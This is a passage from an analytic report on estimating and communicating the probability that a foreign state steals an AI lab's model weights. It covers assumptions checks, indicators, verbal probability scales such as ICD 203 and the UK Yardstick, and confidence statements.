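None of the experiments involved an AI lab. The findings on bias probably carry over, because people investigating a break-in have the same habits of thought as anyone else. In a review of earlier experiments, *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of analysis. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* makes a similar assumption but reaches the opposite conclusion, recommending a repeated form of ACH for teams that respond to cyberattacks, partly because ACH can show them what evidence to look for next. That could be useful to Lab A even if ACH doesn't make its probabilities more accurate.

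The figures for accuracy are a much weaker guide. Nobody can give Lab A's investigators the true share of similar models that come from stolen weights, and an intruder may have planted some of the evidence. Adjusting and averaging can't correct for either problem, or add a hypothesis that everyone has missed, such as that a former employee took the training data to the rival.

Karvetski and colleagues gave people two pieces of evidence that were perfectly correlated, so the second added nothing to the first. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This matters particularly for Lab A, whose analysts would make the same mistake if they gave the security firm's report and the two officials' repetitions of it separate rows instead of a single row.

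A lab could reasonably keep Heuer's list of hypotheses and his table to organise an investigation, but drop the count. At least three people should then estimate the probability of each hypothesis on their own, before they discuss the case, so that one person's view does not sway the rest. The lab can scale each person's estimates to total 100 per cent, then average them across the group. The individual estimates are also worth keeping. In the example above, Analyst 3 put theft at 30 per cent and Analyst 1 put it at 5, and the lab should find out why before it relies on an average of 15.

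A lab might also ask a language model to fill in the table, though none of these experiments tested that. A model might well apply one scoring rule to every cell, which only one of the 25 ACH users managed, and it could read far more evidence than a person. But if it counted inconsistencies as Heuer recommends, it could still end up with a four-way tie on the tribe puzzle.

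## Checking assumptions and setting indicators

Estimates of what an attacker could do depend heavily on assumptions that analysts take for granted. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) recommends ACH and describes 11 other techniques. Five suit questions about capability: the key assumptions check, devil's advocacy, red team analysis, high-impact/low-probability analysis, and indicators of change.

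### The key assumptions check

A key assumption is anything that analysts have accepted as true and that their judgment needs, often without their noticing it. The check has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each premise. Ask why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
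4. Cut the list to the premises that the judgment really needs, and work out what events or information would undermine them.

The check is most useful at the start of a project, according to *Key Assumptions Check*, a set of notes on the method. The CIA illustrates the method with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. The killers were two black males in a blue car, but many people had assumed that the killer was a lone white man in a white van.

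### Six assumptions about Lab A

This section checks the analyst's estimate, based on the security firm's report, of a 40 per cent chance of theft (a 50 per cent chance of an operation times an 80 per cent chance that it succeeds). All the figures in this table are invented.

| Assumption | What supports it | What would break it | Chance of theft if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign service broke into Lab A's supplier | The intruder's tools | Proof that criminals did it | 20% (chance of an operation falls to 25%) |
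| The state needs the weights themselves | Weights provide a working model at once | The state gets a good enough model by distillation | 24% (chance of an operation falls to 30%) |
| Lab A stays at SL3 all year | It meets SL3 on 1 January | A hastily built data centre weakens it, or upgrades bring it to SL4 | 45% if weaker (success rises to 90%), 15% at SL4 (success falls to 30%) |
| The weights are too large to leave unnoticed | They take up terabytes | Slow copying, or theft from a customer's data centre | 45% (success rises to 90%) |
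| The state makes at most one attempt | Nothing; it keeps the sum simple | A second attempt after a failure | 48% (success rises to 96%) |
| An attacker's capacity depends on its staff and money | RAND's classes and past state operations | AI agents do skilled work cheaply | 63% (chance of an operation rises to 70%, success to 90%) |

The assumption about file size is weaker than it sounds. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them in an hour would cause an obvious spike in traffic, but a thief could spread the copying over 100 days. That is 20 gigabytes a day, or less than two megabits per second, which is less than a typical high-definition video stream. The thief would still have to get past the interfaces that make weights hard to copy at SL3. If the assumption fails, the estimate rises by only five points, because the analyst never expected file size to stop most thieves.

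The last column shows what the analyst should believe after *learning* that an assumption is false. The 50 per cent chance of an operation already allows for the possibility that the firm misidentified the intruder, because the analyst treated its report as moderate evidence, not proof. Lowering the figure again because the firm might be wrong would count the same doubt twice.

The assumption of a single attempt is different, because the calculation treats it as certain. The strongest states run enough OC4 operations to try again. Suppose a state whose first attempt fails has an even chance of trying again in 2027, with the same chance of success. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 88 per cent, and the chance of theft rises from 40 to 44 per cent. The analyst might reasonably keep the simpler 40 per cent, since the four-point difference is small compared with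 the uncertainty in the other figures.

### AI-assisted attacks and RAND's classes

The assumption about staff and money is the most likely to have gone out of date since RAND published its classes in 2024. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to the agency's account, summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Attackers run these frameworks, which were built to test defences, on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately.

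The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. According to its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), attackers have run such campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. They automate several phases of an attack, from scouting the target to taking its data, and exploit a series of minor configuration mistakes to take control of the system. The FBI did not identify the attackers. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because of an executive order.

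Neither agency mentioned thefts from AI labs. The NCSC also stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that the agents are noisy and so easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. Lab A, at SL3, should already have fixed most of the weaknesses these attackers exploited. The warnings are good evidence that cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations have become more effective, but much weaker evidence that such attacks would work on Lab A.

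They do expose a problem with RAND's classes, which describe an operation mainly by its resources, although a security level is supposed to stop what the operation can do with them. Suppose each member of a ten-person team directs agents that do the work of nine more specialists. The team could still be OC3 by headcount and budget, but it can do as much hacking as 100 people, the size of an OC4 operation. A lab that could stop OC3 attackers in 2024 may therefore not be able to stop an equally large and well-funded team in 2027. The budget limits have the same problem, because a million dollars buys more skilled work whenever the agents improve or get cheaper.

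RAND's scores for finding zero-days will probably go out of date sooner than its scores for bribery. Good software could help a small team find zero-days, but it would not give the team an OC4 operation's state resources or people who can recruit spies or enter buildings.

This affects the wording of the question about Lab A. If 15 state hackers with AI agents spent $900,000 to steal the weights, someone who classified the operation by its size could answer no, even though a state had the weights. The analyst can avoid this by counting any state operation at least as capable as a typical OC4 operation was in 2024, whatever its size.

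It is harder to say how much AI should raise the estimate itself. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A state with the same goals may still attack more labs if each attempt takes less time and effort, so the table raises both the chance of an operation and its chance of success.

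Defenders also benefit. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

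### Three ways to challenge the estimate

*Devil's advocacy* means building the best possible case against a view the team holds strongly. If everyone studying Lab A expects an attack, one analyst might argue that the state will settle for distillation. The evidence for this technique is poor. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites research in which an appointed devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. Perhaps people easily dismiss someone who is only playing a part. Lab A would probably do better to find an analyst who really disagrees.

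In *red team analysis*, a group tries to think as the adversary would. This is narrower than the red-team analysis in the 2004 Act, and security staff also use the term for practice attacks on a network. In the CIA's version, people who know the other country's language and institutions write in the first person as its officials. A team might draft a memo in which the head of a foreign intelligence service chooses between stealing Lab A's weights, distilling its model and recruiting one of its researchers. The exercise guards against *mirror imaging*, the habit of expecting foreign leaders to act as one's own would. It is more useful for judging intent than capability, and a memo by people who know little about the service may not reflect how its officials think.

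*High-impact/low-probability analysis* starts with an unlikely but very damaging event and works out how it could happen. An armed seizure of a data centre would suit this technique, but a theft with a 40 per cent chance of happening would be too likely. The analyst defines the event, describes one or more plausible paths to it, adds possible triggers, and lists signs that each path has begun. For example, Lab A might keep its weights in a foreign data centre, and the host government might break with Washington and send in troops. An early sign could be a law that lets the government take over computing facilities in an emergency.

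A vivid scenario can make an event seem more probable than it is. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. This is fair as long as nobody then uses the scenario to estimate the event's probability.

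### Indicators of change

Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and check regularly. The CIA gives four steps:

1. Identify the competing hypotheses or scenarios.
2. For each one, list the activities, statements or events to expect if it is true.
3. Review and update the lists regularly to see which indicators have changed.
4. Judge which hypothesis is most likely from the number of changed indicators.

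The last step has the same flaw as ACH's count. It is better to decide beforehand how far each indicator would move the probability. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue more generally that combining structured techniques with forecasting methods would improve judgments about the future.

"Growing foreign interest in Lab A" would be a bad indicator, because two analysts could disagree about whether it had happened. These three are easier to check. The percentages are again invented, and each assumes that nothing else has changed.

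| Indicator | Raises the 40% estimate | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the supplier break-in by 30 June 2027 | A government agency or a second security firm blames a foreign service on the basis of its own evidence: 60% | Investigators show that criminals did it: 20% |
| A quarterly test in which an outside team tries to move a dummy file as large as the weights out of Lab A | The whole file gets out without an alarm: 45% | Lab A's staff stop the transfer in three tests running: 30% |
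| A quarterly test in which ten people with the best available AI agents and $1 million try to reach the server that holds the weights | They reach it: 48% | They fail in three tests running: 35% |

The ten-person test checks the assumption about staff and money directly, because it gives the team the people and budget of an OC3 operation. If the team fails, the estimate drops only a little, because a real OC4 operation would have more people and other ways in.

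Bad news about Lab A's defences can't raise the estimate above 50 per cent, because the analyst thinks there is only an even chance that a state will try. News about the state's plans could raise it to 80 per cent. An analyst who has little time and worries that the estimate is too low should therefore look for evidence about intent, even though it is harder to get than a test result.

### Evidence on the techniques

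Artner and colleagues examined 63 papers that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council produced, mostly in 2013 and 2014. Only 18 clearly used a structured technique.

| Papers | Examined | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics | 20 | 8 |

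The 18 papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and tended to separate assumptions from judgments more clearly. Most of the others expected current trends to continue. In one council paper without an assumptions check, the researchers found a crucial assumption they thought was open to challenge.

These results are encouraging but weak. Most of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper built around several scenarios will almost automatically score well for considering alternatives. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for topics that suited them, or better analysts may have been more eager to use them. The researchers did not check whether any of the papers were right. Only one CIA assessment was built around an assumptions check, and the indicators in the scenario papers were sometimes too general to detect or measure easily.

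Many analysts also think the techniques take too long, especially for short papers with tight deadlines. Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a review of 12 core techniques, included a survey of 80 analysts. About a third of them never used the techniques. Coulthart calls the attempt to evaluate the techniques themselves "modest".

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make the more basic criticism that many biases have an opposite, so a technique that pushes against one may push people into the other. For example, an assumptions check is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it may leave a rightly confident analyst with too many doubts. An analyst who correctly put the chance of theft at 5 per cent could list six ways to be wrong and raise it to 30 per cent. Nobody measures this overshoot, so agencies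 can't tell when it happens.

They also question the idea that breaking a problem into parts makes judgments more consistent. Each part needs its own judgment, and the errors can build up. In the earlier example of a three-step theft, chances of 90, 60 and 50 per cent gave a 27 per cent chance of success. A second analyst who put each step just 10 points lower would get 16 per cent, and a third who put each 10 points higher would get 42. The analysts might have agreed more closely if asked only for the overall figure, but the breakdown lets them see which step they disagree about.

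Chang and colleagues show that nobody had properly tested the techniques and that there are good reasons to suspect they make analysis worse, but not that they actually do. Lab A could run a small test in which several analysts each estimate the chance of theft, carry out the assumptions check alone, and then estimate the chance again. If they all saw the same evidence and their second estimates were further apart than their first, the check probably added noise.

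## Giving a probability and choosing the words for it

An analyst who puts the chance of theft from Lab A at 40 per cent then has to convey that figure to the reader. Intelligence agencies mostly do this with words such as "likely", which readers have misunderstood since at least 1951.

### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the estimates, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

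Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a table that he drew up with a colleague, Max Foster. They first assigned odds to 11 expressions, but decided that neither the evidence nor the reader could support such fine distinctions. The final version had five: almost certain (93 per cent), probable (75), chances about even (50), probably not (30) and almost certainly not (7). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

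Kent reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He wanted writers never to modify it, because "serious possibility" seems to give odds but doesn't. He also noticed that writers who use a phrase like "we believe it is likely" hedge twice. If both halves mean 75 per cent, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent, which the writer almost never intends.

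Some of Kent's colleagues thought the project gave language a bogus precision. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". He admitted that the poets had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers published alongside Kent's article, suggests both camps were partly right. Of the analysts, 83 per cent put "likely" within ten points of 70 per cent, and 80 per cent put "unlikely" within ten points of 20 per cent. But there was no consensus on "might", "we believe" or "serious possibility", and policy officers tended to assign lower odds to the same words than analysts did.

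Vague wording could do damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. But they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to be favourable, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

### The 1976 trial of percentages

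Analysts can also give the probability as a number instead of in words. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this in January 1976, after Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, repeatedly complained about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too.

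*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how analysts added percentages to the judgments in selected papers, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of one series. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving a percentage for every major judgment in that series. It continued to do so until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

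Marchio has found no document that explains why the practice ended, but thinks the departure of its supporters was among the main reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few other readers had asked for numbers. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study cited the trial as a model. One DIA analyst recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that the agency did not consistently check whether its percentages were accurate. Others worried that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement.

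None of this shows that the percentages misled anyone, but the survey doesn't prove that they helped either. Only 17 per cent of the readers replied, and those who liked the change may have been more willing to answer.

### The American and British scales

The agencies had no common scale until the 2015 version of ICD 203. ODNI lists two sets of seven terms and strongly encourages analysts to use only one. Analysts who mix the sets in a report must explain that corresponding terms, such as "likely" and "probable", mean the same thing. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

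| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
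| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst can call a 20 per cent chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps, presumably to prevent arguments over whether a figure is 20 or 21 per cent. As a result, the British scale has no term for an exactly even chance.

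The scales differ most just below 50 per cent, where the estimate for Lab A lies. A 40 per cent chance of theft is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Other organisations give the same words different ranges. "Likely" means 60 to 90 per cent at NATO and 66 to 100 per cent at the UN's climate panel, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

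The American "unlikely" covers such a wide range that it can also hide a large change in a judgment. The analyst put the chance of theft at 20 per cent before the break-in at Lab A's supplier, and raised it to 40 after the security firm's report. An analyst could properly describe both figures as "unlikely". ICD 203 requires analysts to say when a judgment has changed, but a head of security who compared only the key words would see no reason to act.

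### How readers understand the terms

A fixed scale helps only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. They gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

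The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, and the third could see a word's percentage range by moving the mouse over it. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) pointed out a flaw in this measure in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent would score only 60 per cent, although that range lies entirely within the official 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data by measuring how much of the reader's range lay inside the official one.

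| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The fairer measure raises all the scores but doesn't change the main result. Printing the range beside the word helps a great deal, while supplying a table helps only a little, partly because most people don't look at it. Only 47 per cent of those given a link to the table ever clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. In an earlier study of climate reports, readers opened the table about one time in eight. ICD 203 tells analysts which words to use but doesn't tell them to print the ranges beside those words.

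"Unlikely" caused the most trouble. Readers' best estimates of its meaning had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". The average estimate was 29 per cent when people read the word in a report and 22 per cent when they saw it on its own. A reader who is told that theft from Lab A is "unlikely" will therefore tend to assume a chance well below 40 per cent. Kent had likewise noticed in 1964 that calling an important event with a 30 per cent chance "improbable" sounds more dismissive than the writer means.

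Readers interpret the phrases at both ends of the scale as less extreme than their official definitions. They took "almost no chance" to mean more than the official 1 to 5 per cent, and "almost certainly" to mean less than the official 95 to 99 per cent. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports the same pattern in studies of the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

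Words can also push readers towards a decision. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its success was described as "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Lab A's board might be more willing to pay for better defences if it reads that there is "some possibility" of theft than if it reads that theft is "quite uncertain".

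Basing the official definitions on how people actually use the terms is sensible, but readers would still need them explained. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way and found that readers understood them better than the official American, British and climate-panel scales. But Wintle and colleagues found that the public's readings already matched ICD 203 fairly well on average. The larger problem was that individuals differed so much from one another that no single set of definitions can match them all.

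The participants in Wintle's experiment were not officials who read intelligence every day, and regular readers may well learn the scale. But analysts can get confused too. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) asked people for their best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant and, after a short interval, for the highest and lowest values. About a quarter of the 41 intelligence analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent answers.

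Irwin and Mandel also asked which format people preferred, in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants. Most non-experts preferred numbers. The analysts were about equally divided, although most agreed that numbers were more informative. Analysts may come to accept numbers with practice. A Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its verbal terms between 2004 and 2011, so "very unlikely" became "very unlikely (1/10)". Its staff resisted at first but got used to the scores, and the unit's head reported that they paid closer attention to their judgments as a result.

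### How much accuracy rounding loses

Even if every reader knew the scale, a word would still convey less than a number. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament from 2011 to 2015, on 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests. They moved each forecast to the middle of its band, so that 62 per cent became 67.5 per cent under ICD 203's "likely", and calculated how much this increased the average error, measured by the Brier score.

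| Bands used for rounding | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% |

"Superforecasters" were the top 2 per cent of performers each year. Their percentage increases in error are large partly because their original errors were tiny, and a few questions raise the averages. Their median increase was 1.7 per cent with ICD 203's bands and 10.2 per cent with seven equal bands.

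The two seven-band scales differ so much because they round the probabilities of rare events differently. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance, rounding to the lowest of seven equal bands changes this to 7 per cent, while rounding to ICD 203's narrow bottom band changes it to about 3 per cent. Friedman said in comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

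For most forecasters, then, ICD 203's bands barely reduce accuracy, so the study is a weaker argument against words than its size might suggest. Rounding to seven equal bands even slightly improved the median score of the most extreme forecasts by all participants, probably because some participants were overconfident. The better reasons to print a number are that readers misunderstand the words and that wide bands can hide a change as large as the doubling at Lab A.

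The tournament also differs from the question about Lab A. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, and they usually learned the outcome soon afterwards. Experts on weight theft rarely find out whether they were right, so nobody knows whether they can tell a 30 per cent chance from a 35 per cent one.

### The case for words

A range such as "30 to 50 per cent" would show the imprecision of a judgment more clearly than "unlikely" does. People usually defend words as a way to avoid false precision. The UK government says it uses terms instead of figures like 55 per cent because most intelligence judgments are not based on quantitative data. False precision is a reasonable worry, since a reader may well assume that somebody calculated a 40 per cent chance of theft from statistics. But the Yardstick already requires the analyst to choose a numerical range for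 the judgment, so leaving the number out doesn't make it any less subjective.

Some also worry that precise numbers could bias the analysts who produce them or the officials who rely on them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that people have often used this argument to justify vague language but have rarely tested it. As an example of the dangers of vagueness, they cite General Stanley McChrystal's report on sending more troops to Afghanistan, which argued that the plan offered the best chance of success but didn't address whether that chance was good enough to justify the cost. Similarly, a security team that recommends "the best available protection" for Lab A's weights doesn't tell its board whether that protection is good enough to justify the cost.

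Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, favor numerical probabilities over verbal ones. They concede that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers who are bad at arithmetic may misunderstand them, but argue that training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas words are inherently ambiguous.

A numerical probability is hardest to give when the analyst has almost no evidence. Even then, a very wide range, such as 5 to 50 per cent, is more useful than the word "possible", which is all Kent would have written. Both are honest about how little the analyst knows, but the range at least rules out some probabilities. Weight theft is possible at every lab, so saying so doesn't help anyone decide which lab needs better defences.

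Kent also suspected writers of a less respectable motive, the wish to seem to say something without being responsible for it. If an analyst writes that theft "cannot be ruled out", nobody can show that the analyst was wrong.

### ICD 203's bands and RAND's

The study of weight theft by RAND uses numbers, but in five equal bands that don't match the terms in ICD 203.

| RAND score | Chance of success | ICD 203 terms for the same chance |
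|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | Almost no chance; very unlikely |
| 2 | 20–40% | Most of "unlikely" |
| 3 | 40–60% | The top of "unlikely"; roughly even chance; the bottom of "likely" |
| 4 | 60–80% | Most of "likely" |
| 5 | Above 80% | Very likely; almost certain |

An analyst therefore can't translate a score into a single ICD 203 term. A score of 3 could correspond to any of three terms, ranging from below an even chance to above it.

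The word "likely" also causes confusion. RAND calls an attack vector "likely feasible" for a class of attacker if it scores above 1. A method with a 25 per cent chance of success is therefore "likely feasible" to RAND, while an intelligence analyst would write that it is "unlikely" to succeed. The two statements are compatible, since RAND means that the attacker can probably attempt the method with some prospect of success, and the analyst is giving the odds. But a lab that received both assessments could easily think they disagreed.

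The lowest band matters most because RAND uses its upper limit to decide which attacks a security level has to cover. This band groups a 1 per cent chance with a 19 per cent chance, whereas ICD 203 roughly separates them by drawing a line at 5 per cent. Friedman and colleagues did not test five equal bands, but these would presumably reduce the accuracy of rare-event forecasts more than seven equal bands did, since a 1 per cent chance would be rounded to 10 per cent. The difference between 1 and 19 per cent becomes important if attackers keep trying, though it may not seem very important for a single operation.

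### Repeated attempts

RAND's scores apply to one operation, and RAND notes that the total chance of a success is higher if many operations are likely. If p is the chance that one operation succeeds and n is the number of operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, if each operation has a 15 per cent chance of success, it has an 85 per cent chance of failure. The chance that ten independent operations all fail is 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 20 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 80 per cent. Every row in this table would get a score of 1 from RAND:

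| Chance of success per operation | Three operations | Ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 15% | 39% | 80% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |

Over ten operations, a score of 1 could mean anything from almost no chance of theft to almost 90 per cent. In ICD 203's terms, theft can be "likely" over ten operations even if each one is "very unlikely" to succeed. A report that gives only the odds for a single operation could lead Lab A to greatly underestimate its risk.

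The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so knowing the result of one would not change the estimate for the next. Real attempts on the same lab are not independent, mainly because they all face the same defences. Suppose the analyst says 15 per cent because Lab A's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and each operation has a 1 per cent chance of success against strong defences and a 29 per cent chance against weak ones. The chance that at least one of ten operations succeeds is then 10 per cent if the defences are strong and 97 per cent if they are weak. The average is about 53 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent given by the formula. In the most extreme case, a method either always works on Lab A or never does, so ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one and the total stays at 15 per cent.

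The lab's reaction also lowers the total probability. If Lab A detects the first failed attempt and fixes enough weaknesses to cut each later attempt's chance of success to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 46 per cent.

Attackers also learn from failure, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A failed operation may still give a state a map of the network or a list of staff to approach. If the chance of success starts at 15 per cent and rises by two percentage points after every failure, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 94 per cent.

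For Lab A, the formula probably gives too high a figure. RAND's experts disagreed most about state operations, and any mistake they made about a lab's defences will affect all ten attempts. But an undetected attacker that learns quickly could make the figure too low, so the analyst should calculate the total under more than one assumption. The earlier estimate that a possible second attempt would raise the chance of theft from 40 to 44 per cent also gave that attempt the same 80 per cent chance of success as the first. If the first attempt failed, Lab A's defences would probably be better than the analyst had thought, so the increase would be smaller.

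The number of attempts is also uncertain, because states divide their OC4 operations among many targets. An estimate of ten attempts on a single lab may be far too high or too low.

### What a report on weight theft should print

The experiments support putting the number in the sentence itself, with the official term and its range beside it for readers who are used to them. For Lab A, the main judgment could read:

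> We estimate a 40 per cent chance ("unlikely" in ICD 203, 20–45 per cent) that at least one OC4 operation by a foreign state will copy the full weights of Lab A's most capable model during 2027. Our previous estimate was 20 per cent. We assumed a 50 per cent chance that a state tries, an 80 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and no second attempt. Allowing for a second attempt could raise the estimate to as much as 44 per cent.

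The number comes first because most readers would take "unlikely" on its own to mean a lower chance. An intelligence agency needs the official term, but a lab writing for its own board could leave it out. Giving the previous estimate shows a change that the wide band would otherwise hide. Stating the assumptions lets a reader who expects several attempts, or none, work out a different figure.

Rounding to the nearest five percentage points is usually enough. About three quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five, although participants could choose any whole number. Below 5 per cent the analyst should be more exact, because the difference between 1 and 5 per cent for one operation can become the difference between 10 and 40 per cent over ten operations.

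If the report also uses RAND's scores, it should give the experts' percentages for any attack that scores 1 and say whether each covers one operation or the whole year. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains how the British government compares national risks, offers a partial model. It combines an attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability into one percentage for a cyberattack, so that ministers can compare it with the chance of a flood or a pandemic. A lab could do the same to compare weight theft with its other risks, if all the percentages cover the same period.

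## Stating confidence separately from probability

The 40 per cent chance of theft from Lab A doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. An analyst could reach the same figure from intercepted orders and months of testing, or from a quick guess. ICD 203 therefore calls for analysts to state separately how confident they are in the basis for the judgment. Agencies usually express this confidence as low, moderate or high.

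### The rule on separate sentences

According to ODNI, analysts may base their confidence in a judgment on its logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. They should also explain the causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in their knowledge. They don't have to use the three confidence levels, but if they do, they must not put a confidence level and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence.

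This sentence breaks the rule:

> We assess with low confidence that a foreign state is unlikely to copy Lab A's weights in 2027.

One board member might conclude that theft is improbable. Another might conclude the opposite, since the analysts seem to have little confidence that it is improbable. A correct version would be:

> We estimate a 40 per cent chance ("unlikely") that an OC4 operation by a foreign state will copy the full weights of Lab A's most capable model during 2027. We have low confidence in this estimate because the evidence that a state is planning an attack comes from one security firm, which has not released most of its data.

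This removes the ambiguity, but the reader still has to know what "low" means.

### Levels without an agreed definition

In a study from about 2019 that ODNI (2024) later released, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies define and use confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 never defined them. Most agencies agreed on the three names but not on the criteria. All gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most papers, much as Army officers once defaulted to B2 when they graded reports.

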